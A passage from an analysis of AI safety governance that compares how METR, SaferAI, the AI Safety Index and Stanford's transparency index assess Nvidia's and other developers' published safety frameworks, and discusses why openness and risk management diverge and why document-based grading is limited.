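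Nvidia ranks low among the twelve companies, but it did publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues name six others that promised a framework at Seoul but had not published one. Two of the six, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul commitments at the same time as Nvidia.

### METR's list of common elements

METR compared the same twelve companies in December 2025 without grading them. It identified nine common elements of frontier safety policies and recorded which companies' policies contain each one.

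| Element | Policies that contain it | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | No |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Yes |
| Protections on deployed models | 12 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | No |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Yes |
| Drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 | No |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | No |
| Accountability | 12 | Yes |
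| Plans to update the policy | 12 | Yes |

Nvidia and Naver each have five of the nine, and Cohere has four. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine. Three of Nvidia's five appear in every policy.

The missing elements are closely related. A threshold works only if the company tests often and thoroughly enough to notice when a model reaches it, and a company without thresholds has less need for a testing schedule.

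Nvidia's entries on halting are the reverse of what an open developer needs. It most needs a rule for halting deployment, because it can't recall weights once they are published.

A company can also get a "yes" in this comparison for very little text, as Nvidia did with a single sentence about pausing development. SaferAI graded the strength of such commitments, and Nvidia scored 25% or less on its criterion for halting. The highest score was 50%, which four companies received.

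On the security of model weights, METR finds the element present, while Wang and colleagues give Nvidia 0%. These findings can both be right. METR was looking for a stated policy, which Nvidia now has. Wang and colleagues were looking for signs that the protections existed, and they finished before Nvidia had published a framework.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader than the other comparisons. Seven outside experts grade companies on evidence for 37 indicators covering testing, current harms, safety frameworks, preparation for extreme risks, governance and information sharing. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic gets a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind get a C, Meta gets a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud get a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral fail.

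The institute left Nvidia out of the nine because Nvidia has never had one of the most capable models and North America was already well represented. The institute mainly chooses companies that have the most capable models, or that once had them and are still investing heavily, and it includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It judged capability partly from Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, as it stood on 11 April 2026. Nvidia's Ultra came too late to be considered, as it was released the day after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

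This selection rule, like Nvidia's own definition of a frontier model, depends on rank. A developer whose models are slightly less capable but free for anyone to download therefore gets less attention than a closed developer at the top. The institute plans to cover more companies but hasn't said that Nvidia will be one of them.

Nvidia's published record gives some idea of how it would score. It would have an advantage over Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which have no published safety framework. It would probably score badly on risk assessment, where the indicators include dangerous-capability evaluations, trials with people and outside testing before release. Its training data and recipes would add little to its score, because the section on sharing information covers system prompts, rules for model behaviour, voluntary commitments, incidents and lobbying, but has no indicator for training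 data.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Training data counts for much more in Stanford University's annual index, which scores companies on 100 points of transparency. The December 2025 edition covers 13 companies, and Nvidia isn't one of them (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The researchers asked 23 companies for reports on their own practices. They scored seven companies on those reports and compiled the information themselves for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The index includes small developers such as Writer and AI21 Labs, so a capability threshold doesn't explain Nvidia's absence.

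The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers of open models did better on average, but IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Published weights are therefore only weak evidence that a company will explain how it made them.

Nvidia's documents for Ultra suggest that the company would score closer to the first group on the index's 34 questions about how companies build their models. Nvidia publishes a good deal on the topics those questions cover, which are the main public datasets, the sources of synthetic data, the mix of languages, the stages of training and the code. It would lose marks on other questions about risk thresholds, the names of outside evaluators and proof that protections work. It would also struggle with the question about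 overlap between training data and tests, which none of the 13 companies answered adequately.

A good result would still call for some caution, because companies that prepare their own reports and engage with the researchers score considerably higher. Part of each score therefore measures effort spent on the index. If Nvidia took part, it could raise its score just by answering questions it has never addressed in public.

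### Why openness and risk management come apart

A company's ratings for transparency and safety can differ sharply. IBM leads the transparency index, but Wang and colleagues gave it 0% for red teaming. Anthropic leads SaferAI's ranking and the AI Safety Index, but is in the middle group on transparency, whose average score is 36. Nvidia's ratings resemble IBM's more than Anthropic's.

Openness depends on what a company has released, while risk management depends largely on what would make it withhold a model, which a company that always releases its models never has to work out. In some cases the same decision helps a developer on one measure and hurts it on another. The transparency index gives developers like Nvidia credit for publishing weights, but the AI Safety Index assesses whether a company prevents users from training away a model's safeguards, which a developer can hardly do once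 it has published the weights.

Nvidia also has more commercial incentive to publish data and recipes than to name the test result that would stop a release. Publishing helps customers and may sell more GPUs, but no customer needs Nvidia to set such a limit. The limit could only prevent a launch, unless regulators or large buyers began to demand one.

The two are connected, however, because openness lets outsiders do some of the checks a company hasn't done, though usually only after release.

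### Grading documents rather than conduct

The most serious objection to all these scores is that they are based on documents. A company that does excellent testing in private but publishes little about it would score badly, and a company whose engineers ignore its polished framework would score well. Stelling and colleagues give an example of the second problem. In its framework, xAI promised to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card.

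Nvidia appears not to have answered any of these scores in public. It would most likely argue that it does some testing outsiders can't see, and that SaferAI's low marks for risk treatment don't show that its protections are poor. It could add that much of what SaferAI looks for concerns frontier models, which Nvidia says it doesn't develop.

The defence is most convincing for security, where some secrecy is sensible. But at least one company met each weight-security indicator, so some disclosure is possible.

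The defence fails for other commitments because they require publication. Nvidia promised in 2023 to report its safety evaluations, and it can't keep that promise by testing in private. Thresholds also need to be published, because they protect the public only if outsiders can tell when a company has crossed one.

Different methods also rank the same companies differently. SaferAI puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the AI Safety Index, which also considers research, testing and model behaviour, puts Google DeepMind well ahead for that reason. An assessment that counted garak, NeMo Guardrails and Nvidia's published training data would probably rate the company higher than SaferAI does. Testing Ultra as an agent might lower the rating, given how often direct attacks succeeded.

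SaferAI and METR both noticed the missing thresholds, so they are harder to dismiss as a product of the method. An auditor with access to Nvidia's records might find good private tests, but that wouldn't change the finding, which is about what the company has told the public.
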